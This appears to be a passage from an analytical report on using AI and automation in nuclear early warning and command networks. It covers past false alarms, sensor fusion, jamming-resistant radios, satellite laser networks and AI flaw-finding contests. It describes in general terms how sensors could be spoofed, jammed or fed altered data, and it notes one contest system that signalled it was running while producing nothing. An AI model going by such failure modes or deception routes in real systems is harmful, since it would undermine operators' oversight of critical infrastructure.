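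Automated classification seems most likely to have helped in the 1983 false alarm, because reflected sunlight does not climb and accelerate like a missile. But the Soviet Union had added the satellite system to its command network only that year, and the reflections required a rare alignment that occurs near the equinox, so a machine-learning program would probably have had no examples to learn from. Engineers who understood the geometry could have written a rule to identify these reflections, and the Russians later changed their software to filter them out.

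The best remedy for the 1980 failure was also a fixed rule, the cyclic redundancy check, which NORAD added to its messages. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed on the way. The check misses any error that occurs before the first calculation, so NORAD also added software that traced each message through its preparation. It gave its staff a display of what they were sending to the other command posts, which they had lacked, and stopped testing the lines with blank attack messages.

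The 1995 case shows why a fusion program must account for what each sensor cannot detect. The Russian satellites covered the missile fields in the United States but could not reliably detect a Trident launch from the Atlantic. The lack of a satellite warning was therefore good evidence against a land-based attack but almost no evidence against a submarine attack.

### When both sensors err together

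Common-cause failures also reduce how much a double warning proves. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that one in a million of the events the system examines is an attack, that both sensors always detect an attack, and that each also raises a false attack signal in one harmless event in 1,000. If P is the probability that both raise a false signal in the same harmless event, the chance that a double signal means an attack is very nearly

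0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + P)

If the sensors fail independently, P is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The probability that a double signal means an attack is then about 50%.

Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's false signals have a cause that sets off both sensors. These shared errors occur with probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The other 99% coincide only by chance, with probability 0.00099², or about 0.000001. P is now about 0.000011, and the chance that a double signal means an attack falls to about 8%.

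| Share of false signals with a common cause | Chance that a double signal means an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |

Fusion software can add a common cause of false signals. Suppose a command installs the same program in both channels, halving each sensor's rate of false signals to one in 2,000. Suppose also that 10% of the remaining false signals come from the program's own errors, which affect both channels. P is then 0.1 × 0.0005 + 0.00045², or about 0.00005. False double signals are now more than four times as common, and the chance that a double signal means an attack has dropped from 8% to 2%. The software has made the warning system less accurate, even though a test of either channel alone would show half as many false signals.

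One protection is to keep a channel that bypasses the software. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A modern fusion program could run alongside such a channel, but the protection would disappear if engineers later used the same program to clean up the direct feed.

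Errors from a single sensor can also share a cause. In 1983, one alignment of the sun probably caused all five false launch reports. As the reports accumulated, the Soviet computers changed their alert from "launch" to "missile strike", although the later reports added little independent evidence.

### Pathfinder and the Pentagon's new request

NORAD's best-known data-fusion program, Pathfinder, is for air defence against aircraft and similar threats. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the prototype took in live radar data, the positions that aircraft broadcast, flight plans and weather reports. The software joins records of the same object into a track. One feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day. Before Pathfinder, staff had to search such files by hand.

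The most specific public result comes from replaying data recorded in 2015, when a small gyrocopter landed in central Washington after no single surveillance system had picked it out. C4ISRNET (2021) reported that General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said Pathfinder easily detected the aircraft when NORAD fed it that day's data. The prototype also raised alerts in other past cases that older systems had missed.

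These are real data, but the developers knew there was something to find. The published accounts don't give the number of false alerts that the same settings would produce on an ordinary day, so Pathfinder may have found the gyrocopter partly because it was more sensitive. The evidence on speed is no better. Colonel Ross Morrell, who directed the project, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he could not offer figures on whether it sped up the work. Mike Brown, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which had commissioned the prototype, said Pathfinder had cut "minutes" from the roughly 12 available to judge an attack on North America, but he did not explain how anyone had measured this.

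US Central Command also used Pathfinder's algorithms to find drones in radar data that operators would normally discard as clutter, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. It is unclear whether Pathfinder still runs as a separate system at NORAD. The Air Force has since developed a cloud-based command system that combines hundreds of air-defence feeds (DefenseScoop, 2024). In August 2024, NORAD's commander, who also leads US Northern Command, said Northern Command was moving to Maven, another data-fusion system, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*.

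A more ambitious program may follow from a September request for AI tools by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) calls for software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within 5 seconds, and preferably within 2. The software must handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, show its reasoning and the origin of its data, and give each alert a confidence score. It should be able to run with an analyst approving the result, with a person only supervising, or fully automatically.

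The request does not mention nuclear command and shows only what the Pentagon wants to buy. Some of its requirements address past failures. A record of where each piece of data came from might have immediately identified the 1979 data as a test, if that record had survived the transfer into the live system. The 5-second limit is less relevant because processing delay caused none of the four alarms. In a June 2025 paper, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that pressure to react faster may increase miscalculation and error.

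A confidence score, such as the "highest" rating on Petrov's screen, is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 alerts scored at 90% turn out to be correct. Engineers can check the calibration of scores for whether an object is a missile by comparing many scores with known launches, but they cannot do this for scores of whether a launch begins a nuclear war.

### Training on attacks that never happened

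Machine learning needs examples, and there are none of a nuclear missile attack. Supporters can reply that test launches and conventional wars provide real recordings from which a program can learn a missile's type, path and likely target. There are also many examples of harmless events that at first looked threatening. Simulation can supply the rest, including examples of large raids and of missiles that an adversary has not yet fired. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage in a bid.

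This answers the objection for identifying missiles, but not for recognising an attack. A simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would begin a war, and a program that does well on it may have learned only those assumptions. Such a program might also mistake a simulated attack for a real one, as Lin argued about the 1979 alarm.

Even harmless events are too rare to test for the error rates that matter. By the rule of three, a program would have to judge 3,000 harmless but threatening-looking events without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly calls fewer than one in 1,000 an attack. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, when 147 possible threats arose in 18 months, collecting that many events would take about 30 years. Showing that shared errors occur in fewer than one event in 100,000, as in the 8% example, would take 300,000 events and about 3,000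 years. Engineers can shorten the wait by simulating faults, but only those they have thought of. NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, and it had kept no records of these incidents before June 1980.

These problems are examples of unreliable output. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh, lists unreliable output among the factors that could limit or slow the use of AI in missile warning and nuclear command.

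### Deceiving the sensors

Cross-checking satellite and radar data makes it harder for an enemy to fake an attack or hide a real one. To fake an attack, the enemy needs a heat source that looks like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite and an object or signal that behaves like a missile on radar. Producing both at the right place and time is difficult without launching a real rocket. A fusion program could also flag small mismatches that a busy officer would overlook, such as a radar track that starts too late for the launch the satellite detected.

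However, an enemy may not need to deceive the sensors. In 1979 and 1980, computer errors made false attacks appear on the displays while the satellites and radars were working normally. An intruder who could alter data in those computers would get the same effect. If a single fusion program supplied every display, the false attack might also look the same on all of them, removing one of the clues that exposed the 1980 error.

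Deception can also cause a real attack to be missed. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who successfully dismissed the false data in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. An attacker could send obviously false data first so that the crew distrusts the real warning. It could also disable one kind of sensor, so that a program that requires agreement between two kinds would give no warning. A better program would treat the sudden loss of a radar as possible evidence of attack, but this would make ordinary radar breakdowns more dangerous.

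Cross-checking sensors protects well against attempts to deceive one of them, but poorly against interference with anything they share. Better fusion software makes deception through a single sensor harder, but it also increases how much the sensors share.

### Reading the political situation

Sensors cannot detect intentions. Petrov based his argument about the five missiles on his understanding of nuclear strategy, which infrared measurements could not have supplied. The usual reply is that language models can read intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and news, and that fusion software could then weigh these together with the sensor data.

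The 1995 Norwegian rocket launch supports a modest use of automation. A program that compared each detected launch with a file of official notices could have shown the radar crew that Norway expected to launch a large research rocket from that site during those weeks. Such a program is easy to test because it either finds the right notice or does not. A match would not have proved that the detected rocket was the announced one, and an attacker who knew of the notice could have timed a launch to fit it.

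Having software estimate how likely an attack is would be a much bigger step. In the example with 1% shared errors, a double signal implied an attack probability of about 8%. Suppose a model processes reports of a worsening crisis and raises the prior chance of attack from one in a million to one in 10,000. The same double signal then implies a probability of about 90%. The result depends almost entirely on the model's estimate of the other side's intentions, which nobody can check against a record of past nuclear attacks.

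In 1983 such a model might well have made matters worse. East-West relations were very tense, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise would be cover for an invasion. Petrov judged the alarm false despite this. A program that gave the tension more weight than the small number of missiles reported would have classified the alarm as a real attack.

Intelligence reports may also be less independent of the sensors than they appear. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. One official would not assure them that this couldn't happen. If it did, American intelligence would report Soviet preparations, and a fusion program could count those reports as separate confirmation of an attack, even though a faulty chip in Colorado had caused both the false alarm and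 the Soviet preparations.

### Where the claims stand

Pathfinder's results come from NORAD and the organisation that commissioned Pathfinder. They concern air defence, a comparable task, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a system could judge missile attacks.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| Comparing warnings with separate sensor data exposes false attacks | In service in NC3; it helped resolve the 1979 and 1980 alarms |
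| Automatic message checks catch corrupted warnings | In service in NC3 by late 1980; no public count of errors caught |
| A second satellite angle guards against false launches caused by sunlight | In service in Soviet and later Russian NC3, according to outside analysts |
| Fusion finds objects that separate systems miss | Shown in comparable systems, through replays of past air-defence cases |
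| Fusion makes the judgement of a missile attack more accurate | Argued only |
| Confidence scores for nuclear attack are reliable | Argued only |
| Models that read intelligence reports judge hostile intent better | Argued only |

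## Getting orders through damaged or jammed networks

A president's order to use nuclear weapons travels as a short coded text called an emergency action message. It must reach the crews in time, arrive whole because a crew cannot act on part of a code, and match the sealed codes the crew holds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the nuclear command and control system has to work during and after an attack on the United States.

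*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. A new radio or routing program improves resilience if it raises that probability under wartime conditions. The tests described below measured other things, such as how much traffic a radio carried or whether two satellites could link, so they are only indirect evidence of resilience.

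### The present paths

Cables connect the fixed sites. For radio, *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists direct waves, ground waves that follow the Earth's surface, sky waves that bounce off the upper atmosphere, and relays on aircraft or satellites. The methods are deliberately varied because nuclear explosions disturb some frequencies much more than others.

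| Path | Forces it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buried cable | Missile crews, bomber bases | Blast at either end; electrical surges |
| Very-low-frequency radio, from shore or aircraft | Submerged submarines and others with the right receiver | Few, large shore antennas; very slow |
| Sky-wave radio | Bombers in flight | Fades when an explosion disturbs the upper atmosphere |
| Direct radio from aircraft | Bombers, missile crews | The aircraft must be above the receiver's horizon |
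| Satellites | All forces, but submarines only with an antenna at or near the surface | Jamming, anti-satellite weapons, loss of ground stations |

Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater weakens radio waves. A wave loses about 63% of its strength over roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, in the very-low-frequency band, that distance is about 1.8 metres, so a strong signal can still reach a receiver 10 metres down. At 300 million hertz, which some communications satellites use, the distance is about 1.5 centimetres. But very-low-frequency radio carries so little data that it suits only short messages.

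A submarine on patrol also avoids replying, because a transmission could reveal its position. The sender cannot tell whether the order has arrived, so it repeats the order. If a message has 30 characters and each arrives correctly with probability 0.99, the whole message arrives intact only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the time. With three transmissions and independent errors, at least one arrives intact with probability 1 − 0.26³, or about 98%. However, repetition takes time, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves only a few minutes.

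### What an attack does to them

A nuclear explosion near a command post destroys antennas and cable ends. An explosion above the atmosphere does less local damage but affects a far larger area. Its electromagnetic pulse sends surges through long cables and unprotected electronics. The explosion also strips electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, which can block sky-wave radio for hours and make satellite signals flicker. Signals at the highest satellite frequencies usually recover first. Some electrons remain trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and slowly damage satellites in low orbits. After the American Starfish Prime test of 1962, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, several satellites failed within months.

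An enemy can also jam a radio by sending a stronger signal on the same frequency. The standard defence is frequency hopping, in which the sender and receiver switch channels in an order that both calculate from a secret key. With 1,000 channels, a jammer that does not know the order must either spread its power across all of them or concentrate on a few and miss most of the signal. This automation follows fixed rules and needs no machine learning.

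Satellites are vulnerable because there are so few of them. GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025) quotes a Pentagon official who called the large satellites in high orbits "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon says China is developing electronic warfare, anti-satellite weapons, and lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

### Networks that reroute themselves

In a self-repairing network, each station regularly exchanges short test messages with its neighbours. When a neighbour stops answering, the station marks that link as dead and reports the failure to the other stations. Software at every station then recalculates the quickest route over the remaining links and sends data along it. The receiving station confirms delivery. If the sender gets no confirmation, it resends the data, by another route if it has one.

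Internet routers have followed rules of this kind for decades and recover from cut cables without human help. SpaceX's Starlink does something similar in orbit, passing data between satellites by laser. It had about 5,000 satellites when GAO described it. Machine learning could add forecasts, for example so that traffic moves off a link before it fails, but routers can work around damage without it. The Space Force also wants to connect its separate networks, and Space Systems Command has chosen five companies, including Amazon and Lockheed Martin, to work on satellites that would route data between them, under small contracts of $2 million each.

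Relay stations can pass on an order without reading or authenticating it. If the sender encrypts and authenticates the message and only the crew can check it, a faulty router can delay, lose or repeat the order but cannot forge a valid one. That protection is lost if engineers let the routing software decrypt messages, for instance to convert them from one network's format to another's.

The claimed gain for nuclear orders is also smaller than it first appears, because an order is so short that the Pentagon can already send it by several routes at once, without a program to choose the best. Rerouting is more useful for traffic too bulky to copy onto every route, such as sensor data or the president's video conference. It could still help an order when no single network connects the sender to the recipient. The message might then have to go by cable to a ground station, by satellite to an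 aircraft and by radio to a bomber, and software can search such combinations much faster than staff can.

### When every link depends on one program

Suppose three independent links each survive an attack with probability 0.7. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

Now suppose that all three depend on the same routing software, which has a 10% chance of failing. An order gets through only if the software works and at least one link survives:

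0.9 × 0.973 ≈ 0.876

| Arrangement | Chance that an order gets through |
|---|---|
| Two independent links | 91.0% |
| Three independent links | 97.3% |
| Four independent links | 99.2% |
| Three links that all need the software | 87.6% |
| Ten links that all need the software | 90.0% |
| Three links, one of which also works without the software | 94.6% |

Two separate links are better than ten that rely on this program, because adding more of the latter can't raise overall reliability above the program's own 90%. Letting one of the three links bypass the program recovers most of the loss, and letting all three do so recovers all of it.

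The comparison assumes that the software finds no paths that operators would miss. Suppose it finds two more, for five in all. The chance that at least one survives then rises to 99.8%, and the software is worth having if it fails less than about 2.5% of the time. Whether a real program meets that standard depends on how it behaves under attack, when its data about the network are least reliable. An intruder who altered the software could also disable every route at once.

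The links may not be independent either. One high-altitude explosion could disrupt both sky-wave radio and satellite signals, so even the 97.3% figure is optimistic for a nuclear war.

### Radios that learn to avoid jamming

An adaptive radio scans a band of frequencies, estimates which channels are clear, transmits on one of them and uses the receiver's acknowledgement as feedback on that choice. With reinforcement learning, the program makes many such choices and gradually favours those that worked best.

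The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run public contests for radios of this kind because radios with fixed frequencies are vulnerable to accidental interference and deliberate jamming, according to its *Spectrum Challenge Final Event Helps Pave the Way* (2014). A second, three-year contest focused on sharing crowded frequencies. At its 2018 stage, each of the six prize-winning radios carried more traffic than a fixed frequency plan allowed, while four other networks in the same area also improved, according to DARPA (2018).

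Ten teams reached the 2019 final of DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. DARPA (2019) describes scenarios with gradually shrinking bandwidth and sudden surges, and a last round with older, interference-sensitive radios. GatorWings, a University of Florida team, won by one point with a radio that used reinforcement learning to exploit each free pocket of spectrum. The programme manager, Paul Tilghman, said the competitors had fitted in 3.5 times as many signals as current practice allows. His remark appears in *DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge $2 Million Dollar Championship Video*, on a website for radio hobbyists.

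These results come from an emulator that reproduces how radio signals fade and interfere. It connected 128 radios, according to the non-profit US Ignite. The emulator let DARPA give every team the same conditions, but its results are weaker evidence than those from a field trial. The contest also rewarded teams whose radios helped neighbouring radios, whereas a jammer's operator will change tactics to make a radio fail.

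Suppose a jammer can block two of ten channels at a time. A radio that hops at random gets 80% of its transmissions through, whatever the jammer does. If the jammer stays on the same two channels, a radio that learns soon avoids them and gets nearly everything through. But if that radio settles on one channel and the jammer finds it, almost nothing gets through until the radio moves. A sensible design would learn which channels to avoid and keep hopping at random among the rest.

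Nuclear orders raise two further difficulties. The radio learns from acknowledgements, but a submarine keeping radio silence sends none. The receiver must also know which channel the sender has moved to. In ordinary frequency hopping, a shared key determines the channels in advance, but a learning radio may have to transmit its new channel over the link that the enemy is jamming.

### Uncrewed aircraft in place of satellites

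If a satellite fails, an aircraft can relay messages instead. An uncrewed aircraft would have to detect the loss of the satellite's signal, fly to where it could reach both sender and receiver, pass the message on and check that it had arrived. It would also need to navigate and hold its position by itself, because its link to its remote pilots may have run through the failed satellite.

An aircraft covers much less ground than a satellite. From a height of h metres, the horizon is about 3.57√h kilometres away. At 18,000 metres that is about 480 kilometres, so one aircraft can connect ground stations up to 960 kilometres apart, and a chain of n aircraft can span about 960n kilometres. Crossing 4,000 kilometres takes five aircraft. If each survives with probability 0.9 and all five are needed, the chain works only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A spare for every position would raise this to about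 95% but require ten aircraft.

Uncrewed relays have worked in an easier setting. For about a decade, the US Air Force flew Global Hawk drones over Afghanistan to connect troops and aircraft whose radios could not reach each other across the mountains. The enemy could not shoot them down at that height, and the drones relayed ordinary tactical traffic. The Air Force later replaced them with crewed business jets.

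In September 2025, Via Satellite's *Focus on Defense* reported that Kepler Communications and General Atomics had exchanged data by laser between a moving aircraft and a satellite in orbit. Such a link could let an aircraft relay data from a surviving satellite to forces that had lost their own connection. The test does not show that the aircraft could detect the lost connection and start relaying data without instructions.

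Reaching submarines would be even harder. The aircraft that now do it use powerful transmitters and trail wire antennas several kilometres long, which a small drone could not carry.

### Constellations linked by laser

The Space Development Agency (SDA), now part of the Space Force, is building a network of hundreds of small satellites in low orbit, some to track missiles and others to carry data. The agency argues that the network will be resilient because losing a few satellites to an attack would barely weaken it. The network could in principle also give nuclear orders another path.

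A laser terminal makes a link by aiming its beam at the point where software predicts the other satellite will be. Each terminal searches until it detects the other's light, and both then keep correcting their aim while data flow. The beam carries data 10 to 40 times faster than a radio beam and is about 1,000 times narrower, according to GAO. Its narrowness makes it hard to intercept, but vibration can break the link, and clouds can interrupt a beam to the ground. The network's routing rules determine which satellites pass on each piece of data.

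Satellites that follow one another in the same orbital plane can keep a link for a long time. If one satellite failed in a ring of 21 evenly spaced about 1,000 kilometres up, its neighbours could repair the ring by linking directly across the gap. GAO notes that the contracts require a link range of up to 6,500 kilometres.

| Neighbouring satellites lost | Distance the laser must cover |
|---|---|
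| None | 2,200 km |
| One | 4,350 km |
| Two | 6,400 km |
| Three | 8,300 km, beyond the required range |

If three satellites in a row are lost, data must cross to another orbital plane. Satellites in different planes approach and recede from each other quickly, so their terminals must quickly form new links. The network's ability to survive heavy damage therefore depends on links between planes, which are the hardest to make.

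### What GAO found

In a February 2025 report, GAO counted eight capabilities that SDA had planned for its demonstration satellites. The satellites were to make a link and then send data in each of four situations: between terminals from the same maker, between terminals from different makers, across orbital planes, and to the ground. By December 2024, one of the four contractors had demonstrated three of the eight capabilities, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none. No contractor had linked satellites across planes. The first successful link took about 11 months, partly because engineers had to diagnose faults and send up corrected software.

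The launches were also late. SDA planned to begin them in September 2022 but began in April 2023, and the whole demonstration group was not in orbit until 2024. By then SDA had awarded contracts worth about $9.5 billion for the next two generations. An earlier military experiment had produced little evidence about range, because propulsion trouble kept its two satellites from linking at more than 113 kilometres, far short of the planned 2,400.

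Some progress followed. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in January that York Space Systems had announced the first link between satellites from different makers, its own and one from SpaceX. But GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) notes that both satellites used terminals from one supplier, Tesat, so the link did not show that different suppliers' terminals could work together. York describes the links it has demonstrated as secure and high-capacity, according to SpaceWar.

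The January 2026 audit found that SDA had overstated how ready its missile-tracking satellites were. On the Pentagon's 1-to-9 scale for rating technology, level 6 means that a prototype has worked in a realistic environment, and level 7 that it has worked in an operational one. SDA rated the first operational generation at level 6 and the second at level 7 before work on them began. But one company was still demonstrating its earlier design in orbit, and three others had not yet flown a tracking satellite in low orbit. SDA also gave each satellite a single rating, which hid weak components. One contractor's flight software had started at level 4, meaning it had worked only in a laboratory.

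The same audit provides rare evidence of how hard it is to build the autonomy a resilient satellite needs. Raytheon won a contract for seven tracking satellites in February 2023 and asked to end it by the end of that year. Its representatives told GAO that they had underestimated the software needed for unexpected situations, including one in which a satellite loses its network connection and must work without the ground system.

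The ground system was also behind schedule. SDA launched its first operational satellites in September 2025 before finishing ground testing, and accepted the risk of finding defects in orbit.

SDA disputes part of this criticism. It told GAO that its demonstration satellites had met the minimum requirement for laser links, but GAO replied that SDA had lowered the requirement. SDA's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, argues that the threat justifies some risk and that the agency would lose too much momentum by waiting for each generation to finish, according to Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026).

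### The constellation in 2026

SDA stopped launching for nine months after its first 42 operational data satellites had problems in orbit. They ran hotter or colder than it had modeled, had trouble contacting ground stations and suffered propulsion faults. By March 2026, no laser network linked the satellites yet and SDA was about three months behind schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026). It still expected early military use of the constellation by early 2027.

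A launch on 16 July brought the number of data satellites to 63 of a planned 126. Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reported that the laser network was still switched off then. *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reported that the new satellites have gone through their checks much faster than the earlier ones.

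Lockheed Martin had meanwhile lost contact with one of its 21 satellites. Sandhoo said this should not affect operations because the design allows for losses, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026). His claim is plausible, but this loss did not test it because there was no working laser network to reroute traffic around the satellite.

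The errors in the temperature models are more informative because they were a common-cause fault. SDA had to add parts to the satellites still on the ground. Having many satellites protects a constellation well against losing individual ones, but much less against a shared design error or the radiation from one high-altitude explosion.

### Resilience without autonomy

Some of the best-established ways to keep a network working involve little new software. The mobile ground stations that the Space Force accepted in April 2025 receive data from missile-warning satellites and from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. They replaced Air National Guard equipment designed in the 1960s, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*. Because the stations move, an enemy would have to find them during the war and could not target them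 years in advance, as it could a fixed station.

The mobile stations protect warning data and do not carry orders to the forces. Space Systems Command, which bought them, says they can function in "contested and degraded environments" but gives no figures for how long they would last or how much data they could pass under attack.

Aircraft provide similar protection for orders. According to an older study summarised in slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), airborne command posts and relays were critical to submarines, bombers and land-based missiles alike, because an enemy could not target them in advance. These aircraft need crews, fuel and surviving runways, but people have operated them for decades.

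Spare links are the simplest remedy. In the example above, a fourth independent link raises the chance of success from 97.3% to 99.2% without adding a shared program. After SDA had trouble contacting its satellites, Sandhoo told reporters that the agency would need more ground stations. But spares are expensive, and a large constellation has several thousand possible routes, too many for people to manage. Automatic rerouting is therefore hard to avoid there, which makes a separate path that does not depend on it more valuable.

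### How the communications claims rank

Much of the evidence on SDA's constellation comes from auditors with no stake in selling it. The claims for the mobile stations come from the command that bought them, and the description of York's links comes from York.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of path, including aircraft, keep orders flowing when one fails | In service in NC3; largely without autonomy |
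| Mobile ground stations keep warning data available after attack | In service in NC3; no public figures for performance under attack |
| Networks automatically route data around broken links | Shown in comparable systems, including the internet |
| Learning radios find clear frequencies | Shown in comparable systems, on an emulator that rewarded cooperation |
| Uncrewed aircraft relay messages | Shown in comparable systems, with tactical traffic and little threat to the aircraft |
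| Military satellites from different makers link by laser | Shown in comparable systems, by one pair with the same terminal supplier |
| SDA's laser network keeps working after an enemy destroys satellites | Argued only; the network was not yet running in July 2026 |
| Routing software delivers nuclear orders more reliably than sending them by every path at once | Argued only |

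## Finding software flaws, intrusions and failing equipment

Software flaws, intruders and worn-out parts can also cause a network to break down, even without a missile strike or jamming. Different programs address each problem, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Task | Data that go in | What the program does | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | The code of other programs | Searches for mistakes an attacker could use and drafts repairs | Engineers who maintain the code |
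| Spotting intruders | Records of logins, network traffic and programs starting up | Flags activity that matches a known attack or differs from normal use | Security staff, or the program itself if they let it block connections |
| Predicting failures | Temperatures, vibration, fault codes and repair records | Estimates which part will fail and when | Maintenance crews |

### How a program finds and repairs a flaw

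Fuzzing, the older automated way to find flaws, feeds a program millions of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. It works poorly on code that accepts only a precise format, and it usually misses logic bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing without crashing, such as letting in a user who has no password. A language model can read the code, pick out suspicious passages and write an input to trigger the fault. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI has been particularly useful for finding logic bugs.

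To repair a flaw, the model works out its cause and writes a change to the code. Other software then rebuilds the program, reruns the input that caused the crash and repeats the program's ordinary tests. If the crash persists or a test fails, the model uses the result in its next attempt. An engineer normally decides whether to adopt the change.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested whether systems could carry out this whole sequence without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's design and analyse the results in *SoK*. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied members of the winning team.

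Seven of 42 entrants reached the final. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system ran by itself for about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, and wrote most of them for the contest so that the models could not have memorised them. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks a flaw could be anywhere in the code, and in the other 32 it could only be in a recent change. An input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two points, and a working repair earned up to six. Teams lost points for slow or inaccurate work.

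The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11 of them. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

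These totals pool all seven systems, so they are an upper limit on what any one system achieved. Zhang and colleagues found that stability explained most of the gap in scores. Three systems failed severely. Two probably ran out of disk space on a task that needed about a terabyte, and the third never recovered after its central scheduling computer ran out of memory. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, produced nothing on any of the tasks from one Java project, although its system kept sending routine signals that it was running. In a nuclear network, this last failure could be worse than a crash, because the staff would not know they had to take over.

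Accuracy also varied, with more than 75% of submitted repairs correct for most teams but only 31.7% and 23.3% for two others, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. The contest's conditions were easier than most old military equipment would offer, because the systems could read the source code and every scored project came with ready-made programs for feeding it test inputs.

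After the final, DARPA paid the teams to search real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part, and the third-placed team, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, had to build an entirely new system for medical devices because their software usually comes as binary code, which AI handles less well than source code. Much military equipment could pose the same problem.

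### Larger searches in 2026

Newer models have found far more flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

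Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for its own searches of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other models. These are the totals as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models reported | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Flaws Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
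| Reported flaws that maintainers are known to have repaired | 629 |

The 94.2% rate applies to only 17% of the models' findings, which are not a random sample because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. The rate also counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

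Maintainers' verdicts are less favourable. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, they rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also argues that Anthropic's programme has failed because only 217 findings count as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, whereas maintainers have released repairs for 629. He agrees that the reports overburden maintainers, and quotes an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

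Even by the higher count, maintainers had repaired only 12% of the reported flaws. Finding flaws is now much easier than repairing them, so a military that bought only the ability to find them would mainly learn of more unrepaired flaws in its own systems.

### Spotting intruders

An intrusion detector searches records of a running network for signs of a break-in. One method compares the records with traces of known attacks, which works well until an attacker does something new. The other, anomaly detection, learns what normal activity looks like and scores each new event by how much it differs. This can catch an unfamiliar attack, but it also flags harmless changes such as a software update or a new member of staff.

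Anomaly detection should work well on nuclear command networks in peacetime, because a limited group of users sends mostly routine messages. In a war, stations would go offline, staff would move to backup sites and message traffic would surge. Much legitimate activity would differ from what the program had learned, so false alerts would rise when staff had the least time to check them.

Suppose a network records a million events a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff then receive 10 false alerts a day, or about 3,650 a year, while there may be at most one real intrusion in that time. A small team can check 10 alerts a day. But if the detector can disconnect suspicious computers automatically, it will cut off 10 uncompromised ones a day, and in a crisis one of them might be carrying an order. If a person must approve each disconnection, an intruder has longer to act. The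 right setting therefore depends on what the computer does, and a setting that works in an office may be dangerous at a command post.

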